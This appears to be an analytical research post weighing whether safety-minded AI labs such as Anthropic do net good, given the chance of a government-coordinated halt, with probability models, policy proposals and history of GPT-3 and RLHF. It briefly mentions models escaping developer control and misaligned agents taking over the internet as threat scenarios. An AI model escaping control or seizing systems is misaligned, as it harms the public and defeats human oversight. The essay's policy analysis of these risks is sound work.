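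The competitors agreed to an unusual extent, but on something well short of a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he went further and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely. These are mostly reasons not to want a pause, and they don't show that governments couldn't arrange one. A treaty that bound China would also largely resolve the worry about authoritarian states.

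The companies did make some sacrifices. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic continued small-scale research but moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety measures were not ready. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

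Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model that advances the frontier to help make the next generation more capable. It may use the model for safety research during the wait. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even a 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing frontier models, including two from Anthropic in November, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* in the Bulgarian outlet Actualno notes. On 30 November, Anthropic paused further general releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker.

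OpenAI mainly contributed a way to measure a shared limit. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or small piece of text. Its **log-perplexity** is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the actual next token, so a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on the company's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent, since e^−0.91 ≈ 0.40. A model that scored 0.76, or 47 percent, began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or roughly 50 percent. He wants developers to agree on a score they will not pass until they can monitor AI behaviour much better than today.

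This measure usefully covers progress from better methods as well as from more chips. Its great weakness is that it ignores everything after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from models that reason step by step. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

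Scores are also hard to compare between companies that train on different data, as Pachocki admits. Outsiders can't verify the published scores, because they come from OpenAI's private code. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI did not propose where to set the first limit, who should check it or what the penalty for crossing it should be. Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

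Some critics think waiting for the companies is a mistake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. The sale raised $81 billion in November. Anthropic had warned investors that it would need to balance safety against its commercial interests, and its new shareholders may make a long pause harder to defend.

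### What governments did

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, he and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no court can punish a company for ignoring it. It may still prove useful if it gets inspectors into buildings where they could later help enforce a law.

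A national order would need an act of Congress, or at least a very different president. In November Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. Under his proposal, regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release, so the law could cover AI that a company uses only to build more AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the prospects of such a bill, but Trump could still veto it.

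Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that the plan depends on regulators nobody has made trustworthy, and that large companies would write the rules to keep out small ones. Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses the second objection, because it would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. However, a cheap but dangerous project could fall outside the law.

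Competition with China limits how long the United States could stop alone. Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 percent of such a lead if every American lab copied it and China did not slow down. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake. By his own figures, both goals can be met only if China slows down too or the American lead grows.

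Amodei proposes widening America's lead by restricting chip exports and stopping Chinese firms from stealing American models or training on their outputs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three chip bills that Amodei endorsed. They are probably right about delays of weeks or a few months, but a year-long delay is more doubtful, although Chinese labs may also slow down if they have fewer American advances to copy.

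The same measures could make a treaty harder to get. Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping China catch up. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to keep an American monopoly and exclude China from governing AI. A Chinese official who read both could reasonably doubt that China would be an equal party to the slowdown.

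In September the White House announced the incident hotline and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI between the two governments, Axios reported. A hotline helps each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack and gives the people who might one day negotiate a treaty some practice, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop a training run.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would complicate any agreement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether their developers would accept a common cap. A treaty could prevent these developers from training stronger models, because that takes a lot of chips, but it could not take back models people have already downloaded. Users could keep improving those with much less computing power.

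### Choosing a value for h

Expert approval is a poor guide to the chance of a halt. Alaga and Schuett cite a 2023 survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI.) The experts were judging what labs should do, not predicting what they would do. Each expert could also decide which capabilities were sufficiently dangerous, and the statement did not mention rivals who might refuse to stop.

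Breaking h into steps makes it easier to estimate. The American government would have to stop its own developers, China would have to agree to stop too, and the two would need working inspections before AI became uncontrollable. Someone who gives these steps probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.40, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, gets an h of 0.048. Someone who is fairly optimistic about every step, and gives them 0.65, 0.70 and 0.65, gets 0.296, which still makes a halt unlikely.

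A value near 0.05 suits a reader who takes Trump's refusal at face value, expects China to see every American proposal as an attempt to hold it back, and thinks the labs' pauses will stay too short to set them back much. The 2026 record fits this view better, since no government has yet ordered a developer to stop and no rival is known to have matched OpenAI's September pause.

A value of h near 0.30 assumes that attitudes can change much faster than they have so far. One argument for this is that the heads of the leading American labs went from racing to asking for common limits within a few months, after incidents in which nobody was hurt. A worse incident might move governments as well. But h describes a world without the lab being evaluated, so the estimate should exclude whatever that lab contributed. For Anthropic, that means excluding much of the year's progress.

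New events could justify moving from one value towards the other. A US law letting an agency block training runs would considerably raise the estimate for the American step. If Chinese and American officials agreed to let inspectors into each other's data centres, even as a trial, the estimates for the other two steps would rise. The time remaining also matters. Amodei feared in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. Someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable soon after that should stay near 0.05 even if the politics improve, because two hostile governments would have very little time to build an inspection system both could trust.

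## How does a feasible halt change the verdict on a lab?

Safety-minded labs usually defend themselves by saying that if they didn't build powerful AI, someone else would. That alone isn't enough, since a thief could say the same about an unlocked bicycle. The defence also assumes that a more careful builder makes the outcome safer, and that only a lab at the frontier has enough influence to matter. If governments could arrange a halt, someone else would no longer be certain to build the technology, and the lab's own effect on the chance of a halt would matter much more.

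### The defence, premise by premise

In September, Amodei wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Karpf replied that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. Karpf is right that governments could stop AI development, but a lab's decision also depends on how likely they are to try. The claim that AI is inevitable is also partly self-fulfilling, because if five labs each continue on the grounds that the other four will, each gives the others an excuse to continue.

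Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Carefully built AI could also help defend against AI that someone else built carelessly. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

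Carlsmith is much more pessimistic about how much a lab's care can achieve. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem very quickly while humans struggle to check their work. He could still accept the premise that a careful lab is safer than a careless one. It would be true if the careful lab had a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless one had a 30 percent chance, though both risks would be terrifying.

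The premise about influence rests on what Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company influences its rivals more but also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that this approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. So a lab could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

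If a halt succeeded, it would no longer be true that someone will build superintelligence anyway. A lab then couldn't justify building it by being more careful than its rivals, because a careful builder is safer than a careless one but not safer than no builder. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else may develop it anyway, and that a coordinated halt would in principle solve that problem. He also warns that people can misuse this justification, for instance when they mainly want to be part of the action.

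Amodei's case for building AI depends less on rivals. He thinks AI can be built safely and that its benefits are enormous, so he might oppose a long halt even if every government were ready to enforce one. Someone who shares Carlsmith's view should want Anthropic to join a workable halt, but anyone who agrees with Amodei would first have to be persuaded that the technology is too dangerous to build.

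But a halt can be feasible without being likely. If its probability is 0.30, development continues with probability 0.70, and the defence still mostly holds.

### Why the lab's effect on a halt matters so much

The formula from earlier makes this precise. The lab's effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe is Δh(p_r − p_h) + (1 − h − Δh)G. With the baseline values, a halt cuts the risk from 0.30 to 0.10, and the lab makes a continuing race safer by G = 0.004. These cases change only h, the chance of a halt without the lab, and Δh, the lab's effect on that chance:

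| Chance of a halt without the lab | Lab's effect on that chance | Lab's total effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | +0.40 points |
| 5 percent (baseline) | −0.5 points | +0.28 points |
| 30 percent | −3 points | −0.31 points |
| 30 percent | None | +0.28 points |
| 30 percent | +3 points | +0.87 points |

When a halt is impossible, only the race matters, so the lab gets full credit for making it safer. When the chance of a halt is 30 percent and the lab doesn't affect it, the lab gets 70 percent of that credit, or 0.28 points. The feasibility of a halt has therefore cost the lab only 0.12 points. But if the lab lowers the chance of a halt by three points, the total becomes:

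−0.03 × 0.20 + 0.73 × 0.004 = −0.00600 + 0.00292 = −0.00308

If the lab raises the chance by three points, the total is 0.00600 + 0.67 × 0.004, or 0.00868. Whether the lab raises or lowers the chance changes the result by almost 1.2 points, about ten times as much as feasibility alone did.

Setting the total to zero gives the reduction at which the lab stops doing good:

Reduction = (1 − h)G ÷ (p_r − p_h − G)

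A lab can lower the chance of a halt, h, by about 1.9 percentage points when h is 0.05, or about 1.4 points when h is 0.30, before the verdict on it turns negative. The first cut removes almost two fifths of the chance of a halt, while the second removes less than a twentieth. The baseline lab removes a tenth, so the verdict on it stays positive when h is 0.05 but turns negative when h is 0.30.

The rule can also favour the lab. Suppose a critic is right that the lab makes the race more dangerous, so that G is −0.004. With h at 0.30, the lab would still do good overall if it raised the chance of a halt by more than 1.4 percentage points.

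In the fairly optimistic estimate of h earlier, the American government had a 65 percent chance of stopping its own developers. The lab would reach the break-even point if it lowered that chance to 62 percent. Nobody could measure a change this small, and a few meetings with the right senators might cause it. Under the pessimistic estimate, which gives the American step a 30 percent chance, the lab would have to lower it to about 18 percent.

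### Has Anthropic made a halt more likely?

Labs can help bring about a halt because people listen to them. Carlsmith calls efforts to restrain or halt frontier development "capability restraint". Some people think it should be the main goal and that those who work on it should stay out of the labs, which have strong incentives to resist it. Carlsmith disagrees, partly because many of the useful things he thinks labs are well placed to do would promote restraint. He also thinks Anthropic should limit how often it raises alarms, because a leading lab's warnings are unusually credible and warning too often could waste that credibility.

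The best evidence for his side is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed it and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz said the letter noticeably raised his hopes of survival. The signatures matter because the signatories build the technology, and the same people would probably have attracted less attention writing from universities. But many of them would work at another frontier lab if Anthropic didn't exist, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for the letter.

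Anthropic has also helped with inspections, which any binding agreement would need. It has started working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September, whom he compares to the regulators who work alongside bank staff. The White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. An evaluator who learns to check a safety commitment at one company could use much of the same method to check a halt at several.

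Rivals have sometimes responded quickly, too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that a few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans. OpenAI was already working on the idea, so the essay may have affected the proposal's timing more than its content.

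*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic has made cooperation harder. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned about three months before publishing the letter in late November, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media then strengthened his doubts.

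Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He thinks the trouble starts from that sincerity, because staff who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises that help do so become easier to justify. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked falling behind.

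According to Zarkesh, Anthropic at first wasn't sure it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He believes the company has significantly accelerated the race, but he worries more about its "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and China, which he thinks have hampered cooperation within America and between countries.

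The two complaints are connected. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying it doesn't trust others to lead. If it came to think better of Altman and OpenAI, its acceleration would be harder to defend, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Zarkesh sees the same pressure on individuals, because people who have built their identity on altruism find it very painful to consider that their work may be harmful. He says he didn't grasp the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

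In the letter, Zarkesh also praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work on regulation, its efforts to warn people about AI and its recent sacrifices, including the delay to its next model. He thinks the company is in an extraordinary position to do good if it questions some of the beliefs that got it there. He also describes OpenAI's decision to publish its log-perplexity scores as an olive branch, because labs guard such numbers closely and OpenAI couldn't be sure anyone would reciprocate.

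Zarkesh expects Anthropic to find it hard to accept any shared limit that would take away its lead. Every proposed limit has real flaws, so the company will always have reasonable objections, and even its own staff may struggle to tell those objections from self-interest.

Zarkesh shared the reasoning he describes, so he is a good witness to how people at Anthropic think. His experience is weaker evidence about whether rivals would have reached an agreement without Anthropic's distrust. Amodei also welcomed OpenAI's measure, which counts somewhat against the pessimistic prediction. A better test would be whether Anthropic ever backs a specific limit that OpenAI likes and that would hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI.

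### The draft federal bill

Lobbying can affect the chance of a halt more directly than attitudes do. In October 2026, Politico published the terms of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been sharing privately with congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises them. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for an order blocking the model, and no other federal body could stop a model by itself.

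Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours called the proposal "really wrong-headed". The Commerce Secretary would have to personally sign off on each case and prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and the judge would not have to defer to the department's experts. Wiblin wasn't sure that a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction next year would count as an imminent danger under the draft's wording.

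Stop orders would also expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew one. A year-long halt would therefore take nine orders in a row. If the government had a 90 percent chance of winning each time, its chance of winning all nine would be 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent.

The bill would override state laws on published safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reporting. It also listed the power to halt a dangerous model among the things states would lose. Wiblin noticed that this clause wasn't connected to the part that overrides state law, so as written the states would have kept the power. But he couldn't see why the clause was there unless the drafters meant to take that power away. States may well want to use it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing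 OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had some reason to be wary of giving the federal government an easy way to stop it. The Trump administration barred it from Pentagon contracts in February. On 12 June, export controls forced it to take two models offline, and it didn't restore access until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Institute for Law & AI called the June order a de facto licensing regime. Wiblin said he could absolutely understand why the company didn't want to give this administration more discretion.

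His answer was to share the power more widely. Congress could leave the states free to act, or let state attorneys general, as well as the Commerce Secretary, petition the Washington court. Either change would protect Anthropic from a hostile president without letting one official block action against every lab. This seems better than making it hard for anyone to halt a lab.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said it put the company's June proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay. The damage thresholds came from California law. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also to prevent abuse of a substantial power, and he agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that the power is never used. The draft went beyond the June proposals by letting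 a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally. Mowshowitz called that a big improvement, though he thought the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the damage thresholds.

Specialists had mixed opinions of Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs have offered, but he considers it weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July. Nathan Calvin thinks passing the draft would leave people less protected than they are now. David Sacks complained that it would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, as *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports.

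Anthropic promised revisions within days, and Amodei's November outline for legislation is considerably stronger. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's main provisions, and Mynavi News describes the November outline.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) | Amodei's outline (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A court in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | The authorities, under a defined procedure |
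| Who checks the labs | Licensed evaluators | Registered evaluators, whom the labs may pay | Government agencies or evaluators it has approved |
| State laws | Overrides less than the draft does | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may be stricter in many areas |

The November outline would let the authorities act when a model's safeguards fall behind its abilities, without waiting for an imminent disaster. But it is only a set of principles, while the October draft was in a form legislators could pass.

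The draft bill's effect on the chance of a halt depends on what Congress would otherwise do. If Congress would otherwise pass nothing, the bill would create a federal power designed for this danger, though it might reduce state powers. If Congress would otherwise pass the FRONTIER Act or something stronger in 2027, passing a weak law first would make a halt less likely. Cimino argued that some legislators will only support a bill if it limits regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz replied that safety advocates didn't need to accept such a compromise, because the next Congress would probably be friendlier to them.

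Overall, Anthropic has probably made an American slowdown more likely since July, chiefly by publicly asking for one and accepting outside evaluators, although the October draft offsets some of that. Anthropic's effect on China is harder to defend, because it asks for cooperation while insisting that democracies stay ahead. In the optimistic estimate, a lab that raised the probability of the American step from 65 to 70 percent but lowered that of the Chinese step from 70 to 60 percent would reduce the chance of a halt by about 2.3 points, which is beyond the break-even point.

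### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause on its own under certain conditions, but Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

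The defence of the lab gives it a reason to promise a pause only when it has a comfortable lead. If a less careful rival is close behind, a pause may put that rival in front, and Anthropic would lose influence without making anyone safer. But rivals are nearly always close behind. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a promise would seldom apply in a tight race, which is when labs are most tempted to cut corners.

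Zarkesh cites the change as one of several cases in which a safety policy gave way to competition. In another, Anthropic planned to stop offering some business customers zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of what they send its models, but then reversed the plan. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith said that earlier revisions to the scaling policy might have been reasonable, but that they showed the limits of relying on voluntary policies, especially as the stakes of competition rise.

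Amodei now makes a similar argument for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his view that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. That applies equally to Anthropic's withdrawn promise.

Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks in November without having promised to, which counts in its favour as evidence that it can hold back voluntarily. But a promise is also useful because rivals and governments can plan around it. OpenAI may be more willing to stop if it knows in advance what Anthropic will do, and it can't learn that from a delay announced afterwards.

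### Should one lab stop alone?

Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting but both would do better if neither did. Suppose each of two labs values the outcome at 3 if both stop, 1 if both continue, 4 if it continues alone and 0 if it stops alone. Whatever the other lab does, continuing is worth 1 more than stopping. Both labs therefore continue and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had stopped.

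Some decision theorists think that agents who reason alike should choose as if they were choosing for all of them. If Anthropic's leaders expected other labs to reason the same way and reach the same answer, they would be comparing 3 with 1, and they should stop. On this argument, a lab ought to follow the policy it wants every lab to follow, even before it has an agreement.

Carlsmith replies that some current and potential participants say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their decisions don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its choice as settling theirs. He considers whether a lab should act on the policy these people would adopt if they had better values, but finds that less natural.

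His objection works only against labs that really are that stubborn, and public statements are an unreliable guide to which ones are. For instance, the heads of three rival labs backed Amodei's call for slower progress. One reckless company also wouldn't make stopping pointless if governments were prepared to restrain it. But a lab that stops while a determined rival continues gets the worst outcome in the example, even if it follows good decision theory.

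Leaving the race could also influence governments. Suppose the lab's baseline effect of 0.4 points on the race lies entirely in the future and would be lost if it left. To offset that loss, its exit would have to raise the chance of a halt by about 1.9 points if that chance is 5 percent, or 1.4 points if it is 30 percent. If all the acceleration in the baseline has already happened, leaving can't undo it, and the lab would give up a full percentage point of safety benefits. Its exit would then have to raise the chance of a halt by roughly three to five points.

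A leading lab could plausibly do that at the right moment. Giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be a far more convincing warning than another essay. But the company could give that warning only once, and if legislators weren't ready to act, its customers and researchers would soon be working with its rivals. That favours leaving when a law or treaty is close and the extra pressure might be decisive. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out whatever its rivals do, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

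Anthropic's leaders might not be able to halt. A commenter under the post asked whether investors would replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. Another replied that, as of November 2024, a trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission controlled three of the five board seats, so investors couldn't dismiss him by themselves. A large enough majority of voting shareholders might be able to change the trust first, and then dismiss him.

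A lab could instead promise publicly to stop if the others do. In the two-lab example, if the rival believes the promise, it expects 3 if it stops and 1 if it doesn't, so a rival that wants to maximise its own result will stop. If the rival would keep going anyway, the promise never takes effect and the lab that made it loses nothing, so Carlsmith's objection to stopping alone doesn't apply.

A lab's promise to pause if its rivals do would need to name those rivals, define what everyone stops and specify who confirms that they have stopped. Naming the rivals is the hardest part. If the list includes every Chinese lab, the promise may never take effect, and it commits the lab to so little that nobody will be impressed. If it includes only OpenAI and Google, the promise could take effect soon, but the American labs would be using up a lead over China that Amodei puts at six to twelve months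 at most. A lab could handle this by making two promises, one to pause for a few months if its American rivals join and another to pause for longer if China does.

Amodei's existing promise to stop depends on his own beliefs about safety, not on what rivals do. A promise to stop if rivals stop would reveal something about a lab's motives. If a lab builds dangerous AI only because others will, it gives up nothing by making that promise. Amodei has other reasons for building it, so he would be giving something up, and a refusal wouldn't prove bad faith. But if he refused, Anthropic couldn't defend its work by pointing to what its rivals are doing.

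## Have safety-minded labs brought advanced AI forward?

The baseline calculation assumed that the lab brings dangerous AI forward by three months. Like the 5 percent chance of a halt, that figure was a guess. One critic thinks the people who later founded Anthropic helped bring chatbots forward by years. A researcher whose work critics blame for the AI boom estimates that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The estimates differ partly because of real disagreement and partly because they are of different things.

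Suppose a lab finds a better training method in January, and its closest rival would have found it in April. The lab has directly accelerated AI by at most three months, however good the method is. Suppose the lab's success also persuades the rival's board to double its research budget. This induced acceleration could bring every later milestone forward, but it is attributable to the lab only until something else would have persuaded the board.

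The *a* in the formula also refers to dangerous AI, not to products. Launching a popular chatbot two years early doesn't necessarily bring dangerous AI forward by two years. Without that launch, other labs would have started later but with better chips, and would probably have made up some of the lost time. Whether an earlier arrival does harm is a separate question.

Much of the case against Anthropic comes from a long online forum essay that calls the company's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". Its author says it isn't a balanced analysis. It presents the case that Anthropic's staff don't make and mostly leaves out the good they have done. For the early history, it relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

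### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Several of Anthropic's founders previously worked at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. His interest in language models came partly from safety research. In 2017, one of his teams taught a simulated agent to do backflips by having people judge its attempts. Amodei wanted to try the method on a system that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, but the language models of the time were too weak. He and Alec Radford, who had developed GPT-1, then trained larger ones.

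In January 2020, Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as developers add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A company that knew the laws could estimate what a huge training run would achieve before paying for it. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use ten thousand chips at once, though researchers then considered a few dozen a lot. According to Hao, some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach, but he was adamant.

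The essay's guess is that OpenAI shortened the time to something like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The best evidence for this is how slowly everyone else moved. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, but even after GPT-3 its leaders turned down a proposal by Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, to pool computing power for one giant model. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request, and Chinese companies treated large models as one research project among many.

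That evidence also suggests that GPT-3 didn't induce much acceleration at Google or Meta, since both carried on much as before after seeing it. DeepMind did give language models more resources, but the big change in spending came after ChatGPT, more than two years later. GPT-3 therefore matters mainly as direct acceleration. The size of that acceleration depends on how long the other companies would have continued to hesitate, which nobody can know. Even so, a defender of the labs who debated the essay with its author conceded that releasing GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI, with no direct benefit to safety.

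Amodei expected other companies to build such models soon anyway. He wanted OpenAI to get ahead and hold its models back while researchers made them safe. The plan to hold models back failed because OpenAI quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product, which the essay says Amodei hadn't intended. He could influence how fast the company scaled its models, but he couldn't decide when it sold them.

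All of this happened at OpenAI. If Anthropic had never opened, GPT-3 would still exist, so its effects don't belong in Anthropic's *a*. They should count when judging the founders' careers, and anyone deciding how far to trust the founders could reasonably consider them.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises a different problem because it began as a safety technique. Critics say it turned GPT-3 from a curiosity into a product.

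Paul Christiano, who led much of the RLHF work at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions. He also thought RLHF wasn't very important commercially, because developers could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good answers. He expected that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

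In the comments, a critic replied that RLHF was practically the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano found this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT drew so much attention because ordinary people could easily talk to it, and because few of them had noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought they would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he is right about that, ChatGPT made the public aware of this progress less than four months early.

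Christiano and the critic then compared assumptions and found they disagreed much less than it had seemed. The critic was counting $10 billion out of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano readily accepted. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and because the new money was going more directly into general AI.

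With the baseline values, each month of acceleration reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 0.19 percentage points. ChatGPT's release therefore reduced it by 0.04 to 0.18 points on Christiano's estimate and by 0.35 to 0.70 on the critic's. These figures cover ChatGPT's whole impact. The critic attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF, while Christiano attributed much less.

Within weeks, Microsoft released a chatbot that became known as Sydney and soon behaved erratically. The critic, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, argued that the alternatives to RLHF evidently weren't good enough for a product. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Neither knew exactly how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is only weak evidence for the critic's view.

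Christiano also made a "wild guess" that between 2017 and 2020 he was among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which fits his estimate that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He has an obvious interest in a low number, but his estimate is specific enough for others to dispute. He also said that the better argument against people like him concerned their part in training large language models, not their work on RLHF.

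Adding up the speedups from these episodes can overstate their combined effect. If ChatGPT needed both GPT-3's scale and RLHF, and each would otherwise have arrived a year later, then removing either one would delay ChatGPT by a year, and so would removing both.

### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, after falling out with its leadership. One of them told Hao that they felt they were "on a clock", because scaling laws implied that the cost of competing would keep rising. According to the essay, this fits a pattern in which distrust of one lab leads to another. OpenAI's founders started it because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Anthropic's founders left because they distrusted OpenAI. Each time, people worried about safety supported the new company, which added another competitor to the race.

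An early investor in Anthropic commented on the essay that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. If investors worried about AI risk had refused, the investor argued, venture capitalists would in most cases have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price. The investor's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This produces the most money if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work needs it most. The investor admitted that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so the policy works poorly if AI becomes dangerous very soon.

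The essayist accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere, but suggested that the whole safety community could have refused to help, which would have deprived the company of recruits and goodwill as well as money. The investor thought it plausible that sympathetic backers had helped with early recruiting, and conceded that the criticism is fair if one considers what policy all such investors should follow rather than one investor's choice.

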